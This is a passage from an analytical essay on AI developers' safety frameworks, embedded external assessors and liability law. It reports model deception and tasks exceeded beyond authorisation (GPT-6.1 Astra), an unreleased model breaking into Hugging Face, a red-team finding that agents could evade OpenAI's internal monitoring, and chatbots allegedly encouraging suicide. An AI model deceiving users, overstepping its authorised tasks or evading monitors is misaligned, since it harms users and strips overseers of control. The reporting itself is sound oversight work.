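The people who apply these definitions work for the company that wants to release the model. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the opposite finding could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Outsiders cannot easily check this because they don't see how close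 the decisions were.

It can even be hard to find out who does the judging. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both may be describing the same reorganisation. OpenAI's framework does not settle the matter because it sets no minimum number of staff for the work.

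### Rewriting the rules

Before April 2025, OpenAI had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk after safeguards. Its revised framework allows it to release a model rated "High" with suitable safeguards. Both versions take safeguards into account, but the revision replaced a fixed limit on the remaining risk with a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

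The same revision added a clause that lets OpenAI relax its own requirements for a capability if another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if another laboratory had already released a similar one.

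A reasonable argument for this is that if criminals can already download a model that writes good attack software, strict limits on OpenAI's model would inconvenience its honest users and protect almost nobody. But the rule causes trouble when several developers adopt it. Suppose one company blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests, a second blocks 80 per cent, and a newcomer blocks 40 per cent. The first two could drop to 50 and 45 per cent and still be more protective than the newcomer. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company would judge for itself whether it met that condition. The duty to announce a change is the most useful part of the clause because it lets outsiders notice and object.

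Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the core commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. The policy had been the best-known set of "if-then" commitments, under which Anthropic would apply a specified safeguard or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Anthropic's leaders now decide at the time whether to pause. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". METR's count of eight companies with conditions for halting development included Anthropic's older policy, so by that measure the number has probably fallen to seven.

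Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted this in July 2024. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that got in the way of returns, and that companies would therefore discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Gallagher agrees and thinks Anthropic's policy failed because it bound only Anthropic.

Karnofsky's account suggests a more favourable view of removing the automatic pause. If the pause tempted staff to deny that a model was dangerous, removing it may make Anthropic's reports about its models more honest, which could leave outsiders better informed. But outsiders also lose the only provision from which they could tell in advance what Anthropic would do if it found that a model was dangerous.

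### Alleged breaches and GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a public record of changes to these frameworks and alleged violations of them. Its most instructive case is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classified as High in cybersecurity.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High cybersecurity rating requires controls against theft of the model, safeguards against malicious users, and safeguards against misalignment, in case the model pursues something its developer did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

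OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It added that it had no robust way to test for such autonomy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

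The text gives OpenAI's reading some support. Its description of the risks of High cyber capability mentions models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But the list of required safeguards contains no such condition. And if OpenAI could not measure autonomy, it could not show that the model lacked it, so the cautious course was to apply the safeguards.

Critics also did not know how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model. They needed that information to judge whether the misalignment requirement applied, because the framework attaches it to large-scale internal deployment rather than public release. No independent body could investigate the model's internal use or settle the dispute before the release.

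Other cases in the record vary in strength. The clearest of all the cases is xAI's, because the company had set a numerical limit. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher points out that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with models that act as agents.

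The case against Google is weaker. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but a spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the earlier model's evaluations still applied. Google later added that it had run further tests and found the model safe to launch, so it may have done the required evaluations without publishing them.

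The Midas Project campaigns for stronger rules and looks for violations, so its record cannot be used to estimate how often companies keep their promises. Still, California law already required large developers to follow their published frameworks at the time of the two releases in February 2026. Without that law, a company would have had even less reason to explain itself.

### OpenAI holds back Astra

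OpenAI has also provided the best evidence that a company's own rules can restrain it. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It was already dealing with the Hugging Face breach. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that during this period OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

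OpenAI began to monitor all training and testing with tools for its more capable models. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough systems. If staff cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. That expense suggests the monitoring is not just for appearances, which the company could probably keep up more cheaply.

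OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that people had authorised. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

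Giving up a planned release is a sacrifice in a competitive market, and it shows that a safety team can sometimes prevail. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But the breach had made OpenAI's safety practices national news, and several states were investigating the company, so another accident would have been especially damaging. OpenAI might have acted differently without that pressure.

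The published framework also explains little of what happened. It contains no pass mark for alignment, so outsiders cannot tell how badly GPT-6.1 Astra failed or how much better its successor did. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a model rated Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it halted only part of the work on Astra. Some training and testing met its new security requirements and continued, while much of the rest stayed paused. The partial halt kept the promise if the new requirements amounted to the missing safeguards standard for Critical models, and only OpenAI could decide whether they did.

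OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. These practices would include making a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That would address the gap in the testing step if OpenAI makes it a firm requirement.

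### Embedded assessors

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces shortly before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, argues that this misses risks that depend on how a developer uses and controls its models internally. Assessors embedded in the company, with access similar to that of its staff, could examine those risks. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns.

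Such access can reveal gaps in a company's monitoring. According to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began, which nobody could have discovered by using ChatGPT.

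Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded assessors in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. In November, OpenAI named four assessors, whose terms differ considerably: METR, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

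| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months studying whether models try to subvert control | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
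| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of the model at different stages, and records of training and monitoring | Independent reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | One report, with redactions and no results about internal-only models |
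| Goodfire at OpenAI | Help to monitor and debug training | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR has the best terms at Anthropic. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the company's rules for redacting information such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues.

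OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. However, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits on its work, so readers can at least learn if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

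The restriction on Transluce is more serious because Transluce could not publish a finding about a model that OpenAI used only internally, such as one similar to the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That could improve OpenAI's decisions, but it gives the public no assurance. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined.

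Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce itself does not consider its access "employee-like". The pilots usefully investigate particular questions, but they fall short of what Altman promised.

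The companies also control how long the arrangements last. Apollo's pilot ends after four months and Transluce's after six weeks, although OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its examiners, Anthropic would have no legal obligation to keep METR where no AI-specific regulation applies. A month before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

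Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts people from AI laboratories. These ties are a good reason to want several competing assessors, but they do not make METR's findings worthless. Its report on OpenAI's monitoring was plainly unwelcome to a developer.

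### When a broken promise becomes unlawful

A developer that breaks its framework can face a lawsuit for deception. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Most states have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce, and some also allow customers who lost money to sue.

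A company that breaks a promise risks liability for deception if it never intended to keep the promise, or if it still advertises a practice it has abandoned. If it sincerely announced a plan and later changed its mind, the original statement was not false. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by rewriting its framework before departing from it. The FTC has objected when companies applied weaker privacy policies to data they had already collected. But a safety framework mostly concerns future models, so a customer would find it harder to show that a change was unfair.

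A deception case over GPT-5.3-Codex would be hard to win. OpenAI could argue that its reading of the framework was reasonable and that it had disclosed the problem in its safety report, even if only on page 29. A plaintiff might do better against xAI, which published a numerical limit and then released a model that exceeded it. But the plaintiff would still have to show that the limit mattered to customers, many of whom have probably never read a safety framework.

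Penalties are also uncertain. For a first deception under Section 5, the FTC usually obtains an order rather than a fine, and larger penalties follow if the company violates that order. Facebook settled privacy charges in 2012 without a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. State laws can allow penalties for a first deception, but an attorney general must first find out that a company broke a commitment, often from information that only the company holds.

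Deception law thus penalises companies for what they promise, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, or avoid the risk of breaking a safety framework by not publishing one. In an invented example, a precise promise to pause dangerous training earns a developer $20 million in goodwill but carries a 10 per cent chance of a $100 million loss in court, so its expected value is $10 million. A vague promise to "take appropriate steps" earns only $15 million but carries a 1 per cent chance of the same loss, so its expected value is $14 million. A developer that considers only its own finances will choose the vague promise.

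Some existing wording fits this incentive. xAI says it "may utilize" the thresholds and procedures in its framework, and OpenAI warns that its examples of safeguards are not "a definitive checklist". Caution about unsettled science could also explain such phrases.

Anthropic and OpenAI have separated their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers that carry no binding safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI published its own compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. But the compliance document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of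 control, which are not tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework.

Both companies were responding to AI-specific laws that make a published framework enforceable. Such laws give companies a stronger reason for caution than deception law alone. Without them, companies would have less to fear from publishing a detailed framework, but nothing would require them to publish one.

OpenAI has made one set of promises that it cannot change by itself. In 2025 it needed California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to clear its restructuring. In return it signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which draws on POLITICO's reporting. If OpenAI broke the agreement, the state could try to enforce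 it without first proving that the company had misled its customers. But OpenAI needed Bonta's approval only because it began as a nonprofit, so he has no similar leverage over a developer that has always been an ordinary company.

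## Suing after harm: what a claimant has to prove

A developer can reduce its risk under deception law by promising less, but this gives it little protection from tort law, because the duty to take reasonable care applies whether or not a company has promised anything. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case, so the details vary. A person who sues for negligence must generally prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates.

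In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model after only light testing for criminal misuse. A man with modest computer skills uses it to write malicious software that shuts down a hospital's network. A patient dies because her treatment is delayed, and the hospital spends $40 million replacing ruined equipment. Nearby pharmacies that depend on the hospital lose a week of business. The police catch the attacker, but he has no money, so the patient's family, the hospital and the pharmacies, none of whom have ever used the developer's model, sue the developer.

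### The elements of a negligence claim

To establish a duty of care, the family can argue that releasing a model with strong hacking abilities creates a foreseeable risk to anyone a criminal might attack with it. The developer will reply that people ordinarily have no duty to protect strangers from criminals. Courts make exceptions when the defendant's own conduct made the crime more likely, or when the defendant had a special relationship with the criminal. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. A chatbot company may also learn of a user's violent plans, but it has millions of users and does not treat them as patients.

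To prove breach, the family has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, such as fuller testing or a filter that blocks requests for malicious code.

To prove causation, the family must show that the attack would probably have failed if the developer had taken that precaution. The developer can answer that the attacker would have found the same help elsewhere. Suppose he had a 30 per cent chance of success with ordinary tools and a 50 per cent chance with the model. Out of 100 such attackers, 50 would succeed with the model, but 30 of them would have succeeded anyway. The chance that a successful attacker needed the model is therefore 20 in 50, or 40 per cent, which falls short of "more likely than not", the usual standard of proof in civil cases. To meet that standard, the family must show that the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success.

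Direct evidence can be much better than these statistics. Chat logs might show that the attacker was stuck for weeks until the model solved his problem. The developer's own tests could also help either side. OpenAI's staff, for example, assess whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". But if the attacker downloaded an open model and ran it on his own computer, there might be no logs.

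The developer will also argue that the attacker, who chose to commit a crime, is the true cause of the harm. Judges once commonly accepted that a deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. Modern courts are more willing to hold a defendant liable when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock after several burglaries may have to compensate a tenant whom a burglar later injures. Frontier developers would struggle to call a cyberattack unforeseeable when their own safety frameworks describe that danger in detail.

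*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) supports holding developers responsible by comparing them with nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. The comparison works well when someone steals a model's weights, but less well when the model is sold to the public, because nuclear operators do not give millions of mostly harmless customers access to their fuel.

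The claimants must also have suffered a kind of damage that negligence law covers. The family can claim for the death and the hospital for its ruined equipment, but the pharmacies will probably lose because they suffered only financial harm. Ramakrishnan explains that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. This leaves a large gap for AI, because a cyberattack can cost businesses billions of dollars without injuring anyone or breaking anything.

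### The Hand formula and its disputed term

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner should take a precaution when its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

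When a precaution only reduces a risk, *P* is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm. The Hand formula then matches *c* < *d* × *H*, the earlier test of whether a precaution is worth taking for society. If a developer always had to pay in full for harm that resulted from skipping a precaution that passes this test, it would have a financial reason to take every such precaution. Judges usually ask jurors what a reasonable person would have done instead of giving them the formula, but lawyers on both sides still argue about its three terms.

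Suppose the developer could have run a $5 million test that would have removed a 1 per cent chance of attacks costing $1 billion in total. The hospital's own loss was much smaller, but the formula counts all the harm that the developer should have foreseen. *P* × *L* is $10 million, twice the cost of the test, so skipping it was negligent. Now suppose the developer's expert persuades the jury that the test would have removed only a 0.1 per cent chance. *P* × *L* falls to $1 million, so skipping the test was reasonable. The threshold is 0.5 per cent, and honest experts could easily disagree about whether the true figure is above or below it.

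*P* is harder to estimate than the cost of a test or the size of a loss. A car maker can count brake failures across millions of vehicles, but nobody has a comparable record for frontier AI, because the worst accidents have not happened and each new model can do things that its predecessors could not. *P* also depends on how reliably the test detects the danger. If the danger had a 1 per cent chance of causing the loss but the test would have caught it only four times in ten, *P* is 0.4 per cent and the formula no longer requires the test.

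Jurors who know that a disaster happened may overestimate how likely it was beforehand. A developer may make the opposite mistake and underestimate the danger, or may avoid investigating it. Ignorance is no defence if a reasonable developer would have investigated, but the claimant may then have to prove what an investigation would have found.

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns that judges without deep technical expertise could shape AI development in unintended ways. Courts already rely on expert witnesses in cases about medicines and aircraft, but many of the people who know most about frontier AI tests work for the developers.

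### When voluntary standards become evidence

Claimants can avoid some of the argument about probabilities by pointing to what other developers do. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry legal force because American courts often look to customs and standards when deciding whether a defendant took reasonable care. One such standard is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. No law requires most companies to follow it, but a claimant could use it to show what a careful company would have done.

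A developer's safety framework could work in the same way, even though breaking it carries no penalty. If five of the six leading developers monitored their agents during testing, the sixth would struggle to argue that monitoring was impractical. If the sixth had promised such monitoring in its own framework, the claimant could also use the promise to show that the developer knew about the danger. The promise would not settle the case, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires, but it would probably impress a jury.

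Defendants can use industry practice too. If all six developers skipped a precaution, each could call an expert to testify that nobody in the industry takes it. The minimum internal standards that six companies agreed to have by 31 January 2027 could also help defendants, because a company that met a weak minimum could present it as the industry's view of reasonable care.

Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that custom is not the final test, so a whole industry can be negligent. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not fitting a working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one. The court compared the price of a radio with the value of the cargo the tugboat lost. But the judges could look up that price and easily understand how a radio would have warned the crew of a storm. It is much harder to show that six AI companies were all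 wrong to omit a new kind of test. The objection is therefore strongest where safety methods are least mature, which is also where the public most needs developers to improve on current practice.

Kierans and colleagues also expect careful record-keeping to reduce a responsible developer's liability. They draw on research in the nuclear industry, in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can help an operator show that it took care. Ramakrishnan's warning that liability discourages developers from investigating risks is compatible with this, because it mostly concerns different records, such as unresolved concerns raised by a developer's own researchers, which help the claimant. Liability may therefore encourage developers to document their safeguards but discourage them from looking for dangers they do not know how to fix.

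### Product liability

A claimant may be able to avoid proving negligence by suing over a defective product. In many American states, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries it causes even if the company took reasonable care, and bystanders can sue as well as customers. However, Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. In suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

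Even if a model is a product, the family must show that it was defective in one of three ways:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a bottle with a crack in it. This fits AI poorly because every customer typically uses the same model, and the problem usually comes from how the developer trained it.
- A design defect affects every copy. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether a safer alternative design was available at a reasonable cost.
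- A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger that they would not otherwise recognise.

Warnings would not have helped the hospital, because the attacker wanted to cause harm and his victims never used the model. The consumer-expectation test also fits poorly, since the model did what its user wanted. The family's best argument would be that a different design, such as one with better filters, would have blocked the attack at a reasonable cost. But that argument involves much of the same analysis as the Hand formula, including the dispute over *P*. Product liability is therefore less of a shortcut in misuse cases than the label "strict" suggests.

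Product liability also covers too few situations. Ramakrishnan points out that it applies to the commercial sale or distribution of products, so it would not cover harm from models that a company uses only internally, from stolen weights or from many open-source releases. It probably would not cover an agent that escapes during testing, before the company has sold it, either.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

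People who use explosives are strictly liable for the damage they cause, however careful they are. Courts generally apply this rule to uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Some legal scholars, including Renee Henson and Gabriel Weil, would apply strict liability to at least some advanced AI.

Whether frontier AI counts as abnormally dangerous depends partly on how a court defines the activity. More than a billion people use AI, so it is hard to call using a chatbot uncommon. But only a few companies train frontier models, and fewer test agents that can break into well-defended systems. A court could therefore treat such a test as abnormally dangerous but not the sale of an ordinary chatbot. Judges may hesitate to call an activity abnormally dangerous when the main danger comes from what a criminal later does with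 the model.

The best argument for strict liability is that the family would not have to prove *P*, for example by showing that the risk was 1 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent, or identify a test that the developer should have run. A developer that expected to pay for the harm however careful it had been would have to estimate the probability itself, and it usually has the best information to do so. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to run fewer dangerous experiments. Under negligence, courts mostly examine how carefully a company did something and seldom ask whether it did too much of it.

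### Ramakrishnan's qualified defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan nevertheless prefers negligence as the main basis for AI liability. It is the broadest kind of tort liability and the only one that clearly applies to developers under existing law. Negligence can cover internal use, poor protection of weights, open-source releases and careless decisions to give dangerous but non-defective models to particular customers.

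Negligence also lets a court consider benefits that a developer cannot charge for, such as a free tool that helps hospitals find weaknesses in their own systems before criminals do. Suppose that releasing a model would earn the developer $20 million, provide $50 million in free benefits to others and cause $30 million in expected harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. The net benefit to society would be $40 million. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing for that harm and would release the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $30 million in damages to earn $20 million, so it would not release it.

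The example works only if a court can tell which precautions were reasonable. If jurors usually accept a developer's low estimate of *P*, negligence law will allow releases that cause more harm than good. The choice between negligence and strict liability therefore depends on which mistake is worse. Strict liability is more attractive for risky internal tests, which bring the public few immediate benefits, than for releasing a widely useful model.

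Ramakrishnan acknowledges two important weaknesses in current negligence law and proposes a remedy for each. The first is the narrow duty to avoid causing economic and emotional harm. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone, even though a human who did the same would be committing a crime. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the developer's duty to cover models that act in ways that would be illegal for a person. This would help the defrauded customer, but the pharmacies might still lose because no model dealt with them.

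The other weakness is the cost of proving breach. Ramakrishnan suggests a "behavioral malfunction" rule that would let a claimant reach a jury by showing that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had taken care. A model that wrote malicious software for someone who had said he was going to attack a hospital would probably count as malfunctioning. If the attacker had disguised his plan as routine questions about network security, the family would probably still need to prove what the developer did wrong.

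None of these proposals is current law, and Ramakrishnan, a leading academic defender of negligence, does not think they would be enough. The article concludes that liability after the fact is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because it discourages developers from investigating risks, and calls for regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance.

### What the chatbot death cases have decided

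The first important rulings have come from cases about harm to users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, took his own life in February 2024. He had become deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, according to AI Frontiers. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the platform's owner, Character Technologies, and Google on claims including negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices.

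In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the First Amendment. The ruling made it easier for other families to sue, but she did not find the companies at fault, because a judge at that stage assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim.

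The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four related ones from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, so no jury decided whether her allegations were true. The prospect of more settlements gives developers a reason to protect young users. But a settlement sets no precedent on what counts as reasonable care, and evidence that would have come out at trial can stay private.

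In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life. In November 2025 OpenAI denied that it had caused the death and said that Raine had broken its terms of use. The case matters because the defendant is a frontier developer and the alleged harm came from its main product. Ramakrishnan's 2026 survey of AI lawsuits cites the court's ruling in *Garcia* but only the parents' complaint in *Raine*.

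Many similar suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more on 14 October, after the organisation had filed a dozen in California's state courts. One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). California's courts have combined many of the organisation's cases into one coordinated proceeding. This makes it cheaper to obtain evidence from OpenAI, and a decision on a shared legal question could affect many families at once.

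### Claims by people who never used the model

The closest real parallel to the hospital case is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police, and the attacker opened another. Thirty more claimants later joined the litigation against OpenAI, bringing it to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

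The claimants accuse OpenAI of negligence. British Columbia's government, which is also suing, alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). If so, the claimants can argue *P* much more easily than the family in the hospital case. They would not need to estimate how often ChatGPT users become murderers, because OpenAI's staff had identified this user as dangerous. They would still have to prove that OpenAI had a duty to act and that a warning would probably have prevented the attack.

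In September OpenAI asked the California federal court to dismiss the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. It said the case involves local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A disaster in another country can thus lead to a long dispute about where to hold the trial before a court considers the merits.

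On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, though the parts about weapons and explosives will stay private for now. OpenAI had fought to keep the logs secret. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the company failed to show that a federal law on the privacy of electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. The order did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent, but it shows that a lawsuit, unlike most voluntary pledges, can let outsiders examine evidence that a developer wants to keep private. This evidence concerns one user and will reach the public ten months after the deaths.

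OpenAI takes a broader position in the Florida State University cases, arguing that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also denies liability for a criminal's use of factual information. The widow of one victim replies that free-speech law does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A ruling that developers owe no duty to a user's victims would also weaken claims over much larger attacks.

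These cases show that injured people can bring serious claims against AI companies without an AI-specific law. They show much less about mass harm to strangers. Setzer and Raine used the chatbots, and their conversations survived as evidence. The Tumbler Ridge victims were strangers to OpenAI, but the company had already banned the person who killed them. After a large cyberattack or an engineered epidemic, nobody might be able to identify the attacker or the model. Even if someone could, the developer might have had no warning about that user, and the damage might far exceed what the developer could pay.

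### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman

State governments can sue even when no individual victim has brought a claim. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and Sam Altman alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including to parents, while knowing it was dangerous. As examples of the danger, it alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide. In related private suits, OpenAI disputes responsibility for users' crimes.

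The deception claims give Florida an advantage over a grieving family because the state can argue that OpenAI misled the public without first proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But winning on these claims would establish that the company's advertising was misleading, and OpenAI could respond by changing the advertising rather than the model.

Florida's public-nuisance claim is broader. It alleges an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as clean water or safe roads, and a court can order the defendant to end such interference. Judges disagree about whether to extend public nuisance to harmful products. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to do so in 2021, when it overturned a judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers.

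Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which ChatGPT features to release and directed the company's safety policies. Company officers generally do not have to pay their company's debts, but they can be liable for wrongs in which they personally take part. Personal involvement would be hard to prove, since the chief executive of a large company can often say that somebody else made the decision. A judgment against Altman could influence executives at other developers, who might worry more about their own money than about a fine on their company.

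On 28 September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without guardrails from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports the attorney general's view that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology. Such an order could prevent harm rather than compensate for it, but it would require a county judge to decide what guardrails are adequate for a frontier model.

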